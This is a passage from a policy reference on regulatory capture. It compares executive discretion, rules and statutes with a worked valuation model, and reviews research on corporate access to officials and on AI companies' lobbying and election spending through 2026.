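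An agency's formal rule lasts longer than a deal but is usually easier to undo than a statute. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to suspend its own methane rule for 90 days. A federal appeals court stopped it, saying the agency had to undo a notice-and-comment rule by the same procedure. Yet in the new administration's first four months, Congress used a fast-track process to cancel 15 rules adopted during President Obama's last months in office. It had used this process only once before. A company that wants a lasting rule should therefore seek it early in a president's term.

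Most statutes leave the details to an agency, which may drift from what the legislature wanted. Wikisum's *McCubbins, Noll, and Weingast* summarises a 1987 article by Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, who proposed that much of administrative law exists to help politicians prevent this. Legislators can monitor an agency and punish it afterwards, but that takes time and may come too late. They can instead decide in advance who gets warning of the agency's plans, what evidence it must collect and who can take it to court. If these procedures favour the groups that won the original law, which scholars call "stacking the deck", the agency will tend to keep serving those groups without constant supervision.

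A statute with suitable procedures could guarantee a company with allies in Congress early warning and a hearing, which a private deal between officials and a rival would not. But the winners of a legislative fight can still lose some of their gains at the agency. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, a study of how the government restructured doctors' pay under Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, found that the agency responded more to doctors who expected lower fees than to the reform's intended beneficiaries. This was only one reform, and Congress may have influenced the agency in other ways, but the comment process did not favour the intended beneficiaries in the way the theory would predict.

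A statute can also give officials more discretion. While Congress was considering the Dodd-Frank bill, its main response to the financial crisis, the blog post *A Return to 'Regulation by Deal'?* noted that the bill left much of the policy on systemic risk to the Federal Reserve's judgement and asked whether this would bring the deals back. A statute this vague can remain in force for decades while its effect on a company changes with each administration.

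### A worked comparison

A simple formula, devised for this reference as an illustration, shows how these considerations interact. All its figures are hypothetical. The value of an arrangement to a company is

V = [q·b − (1 − q)·h] / (r + d) − c

where

- q is the chance, in any year, that officials favour the company;
- b is the company's yearly gain when it is in favour, and h its yearly loss when it is out of favour;
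- r is the discount rate, the rate at which future money loses value compared with money today;
- d is the yearly chance that the arrangement ends;
- c is the cost of the influence needed to obtain it.

The expression in square brackets is the average yearly gain. Dividing it by r + d gives the present value of the gains, where d allows for the chance that they will stop. Suppose r is 0.10 and all amounts are in millions of dollars.

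A lenient statute benefits the company whoever is in office, so q is 1. Suppose it brings in 30 a year, costs 40 in lobbying and has a 5 per cent chance of ending in any year, so it lasts about 20 years on average. Its value is 30/0.15 − 40 = 160.

Discretion can bring the company more, say 100 a year when the company is in favour, but the company loses 60 a year when out of favour. Discretion costs only 10 to obtain and has a 25 per cent chance of ending each year, so it lasts about four years on average, the length of a presidential term. If q is 0.9, the average yearly gain is 90 − 6 = 84 and discretion is worth 84/0.35 − 10 = 230, so the company should prefer it to the lenient statute. If q is only 0.6, discretion is worth about 93 and the statute is better. The two are worth the same when q is close to 0.75.

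Suppose the only statute Congress might pass is a strict one that would cost the company 30 a year and require no lobbying. Its value to the company is −30/0.15 = −200. The table compares the three options.

| Chance of favour (q) | Discretion | Lenient statute | Strict statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 230 | 160 | −200 |
| 0.75 | 161 | 160 | −200 |
| 0.6 | 93 | 160 | −200 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 160 | −200 |
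| 0 | −181 | 160 | −200 |

A company does better under discretion than under the strict statute at every value of q. Even a company that is always out of favour loses less under discretion, because the hostile treatment will probably end much sooner than the law would. A company may therefore defend executive discretion one year and ask for a statute the next because Congress has taken up a different bill, even if the company's interests and its standing with officials have not changed.

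Whether the company does better under discretion than under the strict statute depends on how much harm officials can do to it. If being out of favour cost the company 200 a year instead of 60, the strict statute would be better whenever q was below about 0.45. A company whose main product officials can block overnight could reasonably prefer a demanding law to relying on their goodwill. Officials can also use the fear of such harm to obtain payments or concessions, a practice known as rent extraction.

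A company that expects the next two years to decide who dominates the market will discount later gains heavily. If r is 0.30, the lenient statute is worth only about 46, less than discretion even when q is 0.6 (about 55). The lenient statute is also worth less if lobbying for it may fail. With r back at 0.10 and an even chance of success, it is worth 0.5 × 200 − 40 = 60, again less than discretion at a q of 0.6.

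The formula treats q as fixed, although a company can raise it by pleasing officials, and rivals can lower it. It leaves out what happens after an arrangement ends, when a company favoured by one president may face a hostile successor. It also relies on averages, but one bad year can ruin a company that depends on a single product, so a cautious firm would give the possible harm extra weight. The formula also omits the possible benefits of a strict law, such as more trust from customers or an end to pressure from rivals that cut corners. It doesn't account for executives who may support a law because they think it is right.

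### Promises that forestall a law

A company that fears a strict statute can try to make it less likely by restraining itself first. Suppose a law would cost a company $100 million and has a 40 per cent chance of passing, so its expected cost is $40 million. If a public pledge cuts this chance to 10 per cent, the expected cost falls to $10 million. The company gains if keeping the pledge costs less than the $30 million difference.

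*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998 working paper; revised version published in 2000) explains when such a pledge will succeed. In its model, companies first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see this and decide whether to organise and press for a law. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a standard. The companies then compete in the market.

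The model depends on political campaigns being expensive. Suppose consumers could spend $30 million on a campaign and win a law worth $100 million to them, netting $70 million. They should be willing to accept a voluntary measure worth somewhat less than the law, because it saves them the cost of the campaign. But a measure worth exactly $70 million may not be enough, because once companies have made some cuts, consumers can campaign for more, and the total may be worth more than the original law. If a campaign would now bring the total to $110 million, consumers would net $80 million after paying for it, so the companies must offer at least that much to prevent it.

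Let Z be the companies' voluntary cut, U(Z) its value to consumers, W(Z) what consumers would have after fighting for a stricter standard, net of their lobbying costs, and f the fixed cost of getting organised. The smallest cut that prevents a campaign satisfies

U(Z) = W(Z) − f.

The harder it is for consumers to organise, the less companies have to offer. If it is hard enough, consumers will never organise, and companies need not do anything. If it is very easy, companies may have to offer so much that they would rather fight the law. Pledges of this kind are therefore most likely when the public can organise, but only with some difficulty.

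Companies also face a free-rider problem, since each would like its rivals to make the cuts. Maxwell and colleagues show that companies acting separately can still prevent a campaign, but in fewer circumstances than if they coordinated. A study they cite found that voluntary pollution cuts were more common in less concentrated industries, so pledges may not be easier in an industry with only a few leading firms, such as frontier AI, even if those firms can coordinate more easily.

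Maxwell and colleagues' evidence comes from 17 toxic chemicals whose release the American government did not regulate. Releases fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992, after a new law had made companies report them. States with more members of conservation groups per person had lower releases per dollar of industrial output, even after the researchers allowed for the possibility that pollution itself affects membership. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency started a voluntary programme for these chemicals, and this may have signalled that regulation was closer. Releases of the 17 chemicals then fell by 42 per cent in three years, compared with 22 per cent for the other chemicals that companies had to report.

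These figures fit the theory, but the threat of regulation may not explain all of the decline. No comparable data exist from before 1987, so nobody can say how fast releases were already falling. Membership of conservation groups may also reflect customers' preference for cleaner companies. Investors reacted to the new reports too, and the companies that lost the most stock market value when the figures first came out later cut their releases more than others in their industries did.

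Experiments give more direct evidence that pledges weaken the demand for laws. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tested how voters, activists and government officials respond to voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. A joint promise such as the White House accord of September 2026, which had six large signatories, might therefore reduce support for legislation more than one company's promise.

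Maxwell and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, such a pledge leaves both companies and consumers better off than if the companies had done nothing and consumers had fought for a law. Consumers get most of what they want without paying for a campaign, and they give up the fight only because the offer is good enough. The researchers therefore support letting companies coordinate their cuts without fear of antitrust prosecution. They also warn that government subsidies for consumer campaigns could backfire, since companies may stop offering voluntary cuts if they expect a campaign anyway.

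But the model assumes that the voluntary cut is binding, for example because a company has built cleaner equipment that would be expensive to replace. It also assumes that consumers can see what the company has done and judge its value. A promise to test AI models carefully may meet neither condition, because the company can reduce the testing later and outsiders may find it hard to judge its quality. Even when both conditions hold, consumers are better off only compared with a political fight they were poorly placed to win. In the model, that fight already produces less protection than would be best for society, and voluntary cuts may produce even less.

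In the earlier example, suppose the law would be worth $150 million to the public. If its chance of passing falls from 40 to 10 per cent, its expected value falls from $60 million to $15 million. If campaign costs are small, the pledge must provide at least $45 million in expected benefits to make up the difference. A pledge worth $60 million is enough if the company is sure to keep it. If there is only an even chance of that, the pledge's expected value is $30 million and the public is worse off.

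Some voluntary restraints even harm the public when companies keep them. Japanese and European steelmakers once agreed to limit their exports to the United States to avoid government trade restrictions. The arrangement protected American steel producers from competition at the expense of steel buyers. Consumers Union, a consumer organisation, challenged it in court but lost on appeal in 1974.

### What evidence would test this account

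If this reasoning is right, companies whose leaders have easy access to the president should be more inclined to defend discretion than similar companies without such access. A company that falls out of favour should become more interested in formal rules, especially if officials can stop it from selling its main product. This change should come soon after a decision that harms the company, and should be weaker among rivals that officials left alone.

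Companies are also likely to praise the flexibility of executive discretion when a strict bill is advancing in Congress, and to support a statute when a lenient bill would replace stricter state laws. Companies that have benefited from discretion will probably try to turn their gains into rules or statutes before an election that their political allies may lose. Those with good relations in both parties will probably be in less of a hurry.

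If fear of regulation drives voluntary commitments, they should become more common when a law looks likely, and most of an industry should join if companies can coordinate. Companies should also put less effort into keeping non-binding commitments once the threat has passed. If they kept expensive promises for years with no law in prospect, fear of regulation would be a poor explanation, and customers' demands or sincere concern about safety would become more plausible.

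Other findings would be stronger evidence against the theory. One would be a company in good standing with a secure administration that still spends heavily to support a strict statute covering itself. Such a statute might help the company by burdening smaller rivals, so the evidence would be stronger if the bill exempted them. The theory would also be doubtful if companies kept opposing even lenient formal rules after officials had badly harmed them, or if a company's position followed its founders' views about the dangers of AI rather than its political fortunes.

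Almost any position can seem to fit the theory if an analyst guesses a company's chance of favourable treatment after seeing what it asked for. The analyst should estimate that chance beforehand from separate evidence, such as meetings with officials, government contracts and past enforcement. Lobbying spending and proposed amendments are better evidence of a company's preferences than speeches, because a company can safely praise a bill it expects Congress to reject. The reversal of May and June 2026 is a weak test, because an explanation built with those events in mind will fit them. Industries with a longer record of dealing with presidents and agencies offer a fairer test.

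## What do other industries show about access to the executive?

Economists and political scientists have studied what companies get from contact with presidents and agencies in fields such as drug regulation, banking and tariffs. Their results can support different conclusions about influence, private gain and capture. A company has influence if its efforts change a decision, and it makes a private gain if a decision or a connection leaves it richer. Capture, in Carpenter and Moss's sense, also requires that the industry deliberately shifted policy away from the public interest. Comparing two drafts of a rule can reveal influence, and a share price can reveal a gain, but neither measures the public interest.

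### Influence on agency rules

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from notice-and-comment rulemaking between 1994 and 2001. It found that business comments influenced the final rules but other comments did not, and that the influence of business grew as its share of the comments rose. The study is evidence of influence but not of capture, because it covered only a small share of the rules that agencies issued in those years and some of the successful comments may have pointed out real mistakes.

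Formal procedure does not guarantee equal influence, partly because regulated firms can dominate participation. *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, in The Regulatory Review, describes a study by Wendy Wagner and two colleagues of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rulemakings on toxic substances. Regulated firms submitted the vast majority of the detailed comments and dominated the informal meetings with officials.

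Companies get another chance to influence a rule when it reaches the White House. Agencies must send their most important draft rules to the Office of Management and Budget, which can ask for changes before publication and meets outside groups that request it. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) tested whether lobbying at this stage changes the rules. They collected 1,526 final rules that the office reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Groups had lobbied on only 126 of them. For each of these, Haeder and Yackee used software to compare the agency's last draft with the published rule, ignoring minor changes in punctuation and order. Because groups probably lobby where they expect to succeed, they also modelled which rules attracted lobbying.

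The median rule in this comparison changed by 11 per cent. Each extra group that lobbied was associated with 0.6 percentage points more change, and each extra meeting attended only by industry groups with 2.3 points more. In one case, drug companies lobbied on a rule affecting a widely used asthma medicine, and the final version took effect for that medicine a year later than planned. The union of Social Security judges also did well. After it met the office about a rule limiting the judges' discretion, the final version dropped a yearly minimum number of cases.

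Haeder and Yackee found no statistically significant effect when only public interest groups lobbied. The estimated change for each such meeting was about 5 points, more than twice the figure for industry, but too uncertain to rule out zero. These figures do not establish that the White House listens only to business. In *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (The Regulatory Review, 2020), the two researchers explain that public interest groups lobbied unopposed in only a handful of cases. The evidence that these groups were absent from most of the meetings is clearer than any evidence that officials treated them differently.

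The study measures how much a rule's text changed, not whether the rule became stricter or weaker. Haeder and Yackee also caution that the link between lobbying and these changes may not be causal. They take no position on whether the influence is good or bad.

Companies often keep lobbying after a bill passes. *Three Essays on Lobbying* (You 2014), a doctoral dissertation whose first essay was published as an article in 2017, analysed more than 630,000 lobbying reports from 1998 to 2012. Almost half of the lobbying that named a specific bill took place after Congress had approved it. In You's view, companies were bargaining over private benefits in the rules that would fill in the law's details. The reports show where companies thought lobbying was worthwhile, but not what they obtained.

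Companies can also influence agencies through Congress. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, finds that coalitions lobbying an agency succeed more often when they mobilise more members of Congress, and that legislators disproportionately side with business-led coalitions. A company with allies in Congress may therefore influence an agency even without direct ties to its officials.

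### What a connection is worth

Share prices offer an indirect way to estimate the value of a private meeting. Brown and Huang (2020), in *All the President's Friends*, searched the Obama White House's visitor logs for executives of the 1,500 companies in a broad American share index and found 2,401 meetings between 2009 and 2015. From the day before a meeting to ten days after it, the visiting company's shares rose about 0.38 per cent more than expected. For a company worth $36 billion, that is roughly $137 million. The gain was 0.51 per cent for companies that had given more to Obama's campaign than to his opponent's, and 0.27 per cent for the rest.

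Executives might visit when their companies already have good news coming. In their 2017 working paper, Brown and Huang looked for a similar gain around cancelled visits and found none, but they had only 24 to study. The 2016 election was a better test, because companies could not choose its date and few investors expected Trump to win. Over the next three days, shares in companies with access to the Obama White House did about 0.70 per cent worse than shares in similar companies without it. This comparison is still imperfect, because the election changed what investors expected from many policies, and the frequent visitors may have had more to lose from those changes.

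The working paper also looked for the source of the gains. In the year after a visit, companies won more federal contracts than similar companies that had not visited, and about two-thirds of the increase came from contracts awarded without full and open competition. But the researchers estimated the extra profit at about $34 million for the average company, which explained only about a ninth of the rise in share value. They also found more positive news about visiting companies' dealings with regulators, though not significantly less negative news. This is a weak measure of regulatory leniency, because software classified the articles by counting positive and negative words. One article classified as positive reported that a bank had settled a Securities and Exchange Commission inquiry.

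These results suggest a private gain, and the contracts also suggest some influence. They don't show that officials sacrificed the public interest, since a meeting might have helped the government find a capable supplier. Researchers could study the question only because the White House published its visitor logs, as Brown and Huang pointed out in an article excerpted by the freedom-of-information group NFOIC.

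Connections seem to be worth much more in a crisis. In November 2008, news broke that President-elect Obama would nominate Timothy Geithner, then head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, as Treasury secretary. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2016) report in *The Value of Connections in Turbulent Times* that financial firms connected to Geithner gained about 6 per cent relative to similar firms after one full day of trading, and about 12 per cent after ten. An earlier draft measured connections by whether a firm was headquartered in New York, whether its executives had met Geithner in 2007 or 2008, and whether they had served with him on non-profit boards. The connected firms' shares did unusually badly when reports about his taxes put his confirmation in doubt, which makes it more likely that investors were reacting to Geithner himself and not to other news about the banks.

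Investors may have expected favours from Geithner, but the 2013 working paper suggests that they may instead have expected him to rely on a small network of financial executives for advice. That would be closer to cultural capture, which James Kwak, who co-wrote the paper, has described elsewhere. Either way, the prices reflect what investors expected, not what Geithner did. Acemoglu and his colleagues limit their conclusion to times of acute crisis and unusually wide discretion. Brown and Huang cite a 2012 study which found that investors placed no significant value on personal ties to Vice President Dick Cheney.

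Lobbyists' fees provide another estimate of what access is worth. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue immediately fell by 24 per cent, and the fall was long-lasting. The lobbyist still knew how the Senate worked, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010) quotes an earlier version of the paper, which found a similar fall in a small group of cases where the senator's exit was unexpected.

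This is a private gain for the lobbyists. Their clients may have received valuable help or paid for access that changed nothing. The study covers the Senate, where each member is one of a hundred, so it is weak evidence for the size of the effect in the executive branch. But it shows how quickly a connection to one person can lose its value, and a company that relies on a friendly president or adviser faces the same risk.

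### Relief from tariffs, case by case

Tariff exemptions are a closer parallel to decisions about individual AI models, because officials judge one application at a time under loose criteria. In 2018 Trump began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, and they eventually covered imports worth about $550 billion a year. Importers could ask the Office of the US Trade Representative to exempt a product. The office was supposed to consider whether the tariff would seriously harm American interests, whether substitutes were available outside China, and whether the product was strategically important to China.

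In *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024) examined 7,015 applications from publicly traded companies, of which the office approved 14.6 per cent. They compared the decisions with donations made during the 2016 election cycle by the companies' political action committees, the funds through which American companies organise campaign giving. They also allowed for differences in company size, industry and product.

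An increase of one standard deviation in giving to Republicans raised a company's chance of approval by 3.94 percentage points, from an average of 14.6 per cent to about 18.5. The same increase in giving to Democrats lowered it by 3.40 points, to about 11.2 per cent. More spending on lobbying was associated with a rise of 2.15 points, but this result lost statistical significance in several of the researchers' checks.

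Well-connected companies might do better because they give officials more useful information, but that doesn't explain the penalty for supporting Democrats, since donating to the other party does not make a company's information worse. Fotak and colleagues conclude that the administration used exemptions to reward supporters and punish opponents.

But political ties did not decide most applications. The office almost never exempted products on a list of China's industrial priorities, as its own criteria implied. The researchers estimate that without political spending it would have approved about 930 applications instead of 1,024. Judging by share prices, an approval was worth about $51 million to the median company. Rivals got some of the benefit, because each exemption covered every company that imported the product.

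The same administration ran a separate exemption scheme for its steel and aluminium tariffs. The Commerce Department published applications and invited objections, and an inspector general monitored the process. Fotak and colleagues studied 14,671 of these applications and found no link between political spending and approval. They attribute the difference to better oversight and transparency. They may be right, but the department approved nearly 89 per cent of these applications. When almost everyone gets relief, officials have much less to ration and favouritism is harder to detect.

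Congress has also suspended tariffs on particular products. Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013), in *Protection for Free*, studied its decisions from 1999 to 2006. According to Fotak and colleagues' summary of this research, a suspension was less likely when other firms objected, partly because the bills needed unanimous consent. An applicant to the trade office, by contrast, did not need the support of both parties.

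The China tariffs are therefore good evidence of political favouritism and private gain, but they don't fit the definition of capture well. The companies donated about two years before the tariffs, which investors had mostly not expected, so it is very unlikely that they gave in order to win exemptions. Punishing a company for its past donations also looks more like an official using power over industry than like industry controlling an official. Fotak and colleagues warn that an administration could create obstacles and then remove them for its donors, which would come close to rent extraction.

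Their study covers only one administration. In a later brief for the Cato Institute, they say they were only then obtaining data on the relatively few exemptions handled under President Biden. The evidence on the tariffs of 2025 comes mainly from journalists. Reason's *These 4 Industries Successfully Lobbied Trump for Tariff Exemptions* credits lobbying for several exemptions from the tariffs announced that April, but does not measure how much difference lobbying made. ProPublica's *Trump's Tariff Exemptions Benefit Politically Connected Companies* describes an unexplained exemption for resins. A lobbyist told its reporters that the cause might be corruption or incompetence. Without records of how officials decided, outsiders cannot easily tell which.

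### Evidence that companies gain little

Other research suggests that campaign money buys companies very little. In *Quid Pro Quo?*, Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch (2020) compared companies that had funded narrow winners with companies that had funded narrow losers. Luck largely decides close elections, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. On average, companies did not benefit when a candidate they had funded took office.

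This design deals with a problem in many accusations of favouritism, which is that companies tend to support politicians who already agree with them. Kellogg Insight (2017) gives the example of energy companies, which contributed nearly $1 million to Trump's 2016 campaign. He later made decisions that helped them, but he had strongly supported the industry from the start, and nobody knows what he would have done without the money.

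An average of zero doesn't rule out individual cases of corruption, as Fowler and his colleagues acknowledge. The donations were also small. The Public Affairs Council's *No PAC Money Quid Pro Quo*, a trade body's summary of the study, refers to $10,000 per election cycle. It also notes that the study had limited data from after 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision let companies spend unlimited sums independently of candidates. A donation pays off only if it buys access, the access changes what the politician does, and that changes policy.

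*Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* reaches a similar conclusion by another method. It found that share prices barely reacted to regulatory decisions that affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving. But Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, found large effects in close special elections, which are held to fill seats vacated mid-term. Having backed the winner rather than the loser was worth 1.7 to 6.8 per cent of a company's share value. These elections are uncommon, so a few unusual races could have a large effect on his result.

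Fowler's and Fotak's results may both be right. A single legislator can rarely deliver a policy, whereas the trade office could grant an exemption on its own. A donation might therefore do almost nothing for the average company and still matter where one office has wide discretion. None of these studies tests that explanation directly. Fotak and colleagues also found no sign that giving to Trump's inauguration helped a company win exemptions.

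Even a consistent advantage for large companies may have a cause other than capture. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) uses a mathematical model to examine whether a regulator could favour large firms without being under their control. The paper has no sample or measured effect. In the model, a regulator, such as one that approves medicines, gradually learns about a product while facing varying political pressure. At each point it can approve the product or wait for more evidence, and it should approve once the value of learning more no longer justifies the delay.

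A large company may reach that point sooner because it can afford better evidence. If it tests its drug on four times as many patients as a small rival, the random error in its estimate is half as large. A regulator applying the same standard to both may then approve the large company's drug first, even if the drugs are equally good. Well-organised patients can also make delay more damaging for the regulator, whoever makes the drug. An analyst who looks only at approval times could easily mistake either effect for capture.

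### How far these findings apply to AI

Nobody can repeat most of these studies on frontier AI, because only a few companies build the models. Fotak and colleagues used thousands of applications to detect shifts of three or four percentage points. With half a dozen developers and perhaps twenty decisions, an effect that small would be impossible to distinguish from chance. Anyone who alleges capture in AI will need detailed evidence about particular decisions, such as messages, successive drafts and testimony.

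The small number of companies may also change how lobbying works. Haeder and Yackee expected the White House to respond less when groups oppose one another, but their results only partly support this. Frontier developers oppose one another too, as they did over the testing order of May 2026, and this could limit what any one of them obtains. But the contest is still mostly between companies, and the public may have no more influence than it had in rule review.

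The stakes in AI are far higher than the $51 million that a typical tariff exemption was worth, so companies have much more reason to seek access. Higher stakes also attract more attention, and decisions about frontier models repeatedly made national news in 2026, which tariff exemptions for grill parts seldom do. A president therefore takes a greater political risk by favouring one AI developer, but only if the public learns of the decision.

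Because AI changes quickly, the 2008 financial crisis is a better guide to AI policy than ordinary rulemaking is. Officials in 2008 had to act before settled rules existed, and they relied heavily on people they already knew. Officials who deal with new AI models are often in a similar position. But a financial crisis usually passes within a year or two, and courts and Congress can then reassert their authority. If AI keeps advancing quickly, officials may have to act without settled rules for much longer.

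Officials also depend on AI companies' own tests, just as drug regulators depend on trials that are mostly run by drug companies. But the Food and Drug Administration can demand particular evidence and refuse to approve a drug without it, while CAISI, the federal testing centre for AI, can do neither. An AI developer therefore has more control over what officials learn than a drug company does, and a tie to a senior official could matter more when officials have little evidence.

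Carpenter's argument applies here too. A leading developer might get faster clearance than a start-up because it has influence, or because it can pay for more thorough testing. To tell which, an investigator would have to check how officials treated equally strong evidence from a smaller company or one that had fallen out of favour.

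## How do AI companies influence policy?

AI companies lobby officials, spend money on elections, supply much of the research that officials read, and hire former government employees. Outsiders can measure some of this activity, but spending is a poor guide to results. A private conversation with the president or a senior adviser may matter more than any of these activities, and it usually leaves no public record.

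### What experts and news reports describe

In one of the earliest systematic studies of the subject, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked in the United States, mainly at universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The experts named 14 goals for AI regulation, but only preventing harm came up in nearly every interview.

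Most of the experts feared weak rules, such as an exemption for particular companies, reliance on self-regulation, or a law that puts duties on the businesses that use a model instead of its developer. Some also worried about lax enforcement. One recalled that Facebook had let advertisers target housing advertisements by race, and said regulators had sometimes let technology companies break old rules for ten years because the regulators didn't understand the new products. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy.

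The table lists the six channels of influence that came up most often, and three that few experts considered important.

| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding research, or lending the computing power it needs |
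| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models, or publishing only flattering ones |
| Status | 7 | Using the prestige of executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing the news coverage that officials see |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money, speaking invitations and similar favours |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Slowing down the bodies that write technical standards |
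| Information overload | 1 | Sending officials more material than they can assess |

Companies often set the agenda by arguing, for example, that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China. A company can also publish its own safety policy early, so that officials treat it as the starting point for a rule. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight over technical details because they know far more about them than their opponents do.

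These numbers reflect what the experts thought was important and don't measure what worked. The interviews took place before Trump returned to office, so they don't cover any of the White House decisions of 2026.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of "corporate capture" from earlier research and media reports, then looked for them in 100 news articles. The articles appeared between 2023 and 2025 around four events: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, and international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

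The paper identified 249 cases, or about 2.5 per article. One of the two most common groups was "narrative capture", chiefly claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape. The other, "elusion of law", covers violations and disputed interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

Some of these cases would not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. An executive who claims that a rule would stifle innovation may be right, or may persuade nobody. A company that breaks copyright law has not necessarily changed the law or its enforcement. The totals also depend on what journalists chose to cover, and stories about big public events probably cover speeches more than quiet meetings with officials.

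Arguments rank at or near the top in both studies, which suggests that companies rely heavily on persuasion. But arguments are the easiest kind of influence for outsiders to notice. Neither study measures how policy would have differed without industry pressure.

### Lobbying

Federal law requires companies that lobby to report their spending every quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta spent $5.9 million, more than any other big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 22 per cent more than in the second quarter and nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the watchdog group POGO's investigation *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

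The headline of 24 ore's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), an Albanian news report, gives a lower total for the three companies, at nearly $6 million. The totals may differ because a company and the outside firms it hires may both report the same payment, making it easy to count twice.

Meta's lobbying spending has hardly changed. It was $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), ahead of Amazon at $4.4 million, Google at $3.6 million, Apple at $2.5 million, Microsoft at $2 million and Nvidia at $1.9 million. Anthropic passed $1 million for the first time that quarter. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, and more in the first half of that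 year than in all of 2025. It outspent OpenAI and lobbied on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards.

Google's parent Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, according to the campaign group Issue One (2026). That is about three lobbyists for every five members of Congress. But the larger companies also lobby on taxes, trade, privacy and other subjects. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. This figure is imprecise because each lobbying filing gives a single total for all the subjects it covers.

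Higher spending does not necessarily mean more pressure against regulation. Anthropic has spent heavily to support new rules, although the head of an advocacy group told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Lobbying filings name the bills and subjects discussed but do not have to state the company's position, so two companies that want opposite things from the same bill can file nearly identical reports.

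### What the filings leave out

Most contact between technology executives and the president never appears in a lobbying report. The law counts employees as lobbyists only if they contact officials more than once and spend at least 20 per cent of their working time on lobbying over three months, which is about 104 hours for someone who works 40 hours a week. A chief executive who rings the president for ten minutes is far below that threshold, and the call would add almost nothing to the company's reported lobbying spending.

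Professional lobbyists who meet officials must disclose which agency or house of Congress they contacted, but not whom they met, when they met or what they requested. Axios could report that Anthropic's lobbyists had met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, but the filings would not show what they asked for. The law also exempts some contacts, including written answers to an official's request for specific information. This exemption could matter a great deal in AI policy, where officials often need companies to explain their products.

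Other records do not reliably show companies' contacts with the president and his closest advisers either. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request documents from federal agencies, does not cover them. The public cannot request a president's own records until five years after he leaves office. Presidents can also keep most White House visitor logs private, as Trump did in his first term, and the logs do not record phone calls.

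Public information about the calls before the cancelled testing order of May 2026 therefore comes mainly from journalists and their sources. Those sources may have reasons to exaggerate or play down a company's role. The gap in the record also makes it hard to tell whether companies prefer executive discretion to statutes. Lobbying on a bill leaves a written record, so a company that relied mainly on friends in the White House could look politically inactive.

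### Election spending

Donations and gifts came up as an important way to influence policy in only four of the interviews Wei and colleagues conducted in early 2024, although another expert expected them to become one. By September 2026, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups linked to the industry, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The donors included OpenAI, Anthropic, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

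Much of the money went to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes two rival networks. OpenAI's president and some of its investors paid for Leading the Future, which started in August 2025. Public First, which supports tighter regulation, started a few months later to oppose it. Public First's donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

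Anthropic itself gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group in the same network, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). Earle calls the group a super PAC, while Sledge describes it as a nonprofit and adds that Anthropic barred it from using the company's money on elections. But Earle reports that the group gave $3 million to a committee supporting a congressional candidate. That could be consistent with the restriction if the $3 million came from other donors. Even so, a restricted gift can indirectly help a group's election work by paying for other activities the group would otherwise have had to fund itself.

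That candidate was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries across the country, including $21.3 million (about 42 per cent) supporting or opposing him. Groups affiliated with Anthropic spent about $10 million supporting him, according to Earle, while Leading the Future attacked him. He lost to Micah Lasher in June.

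Bores's defeat was a victory for Leading the Future, but it is unclear how much the money mattered, since both sides spent heavily and he might have lost anyway. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reported that Bores told The Intercept the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". If so, it may have harmed the industry in other races.

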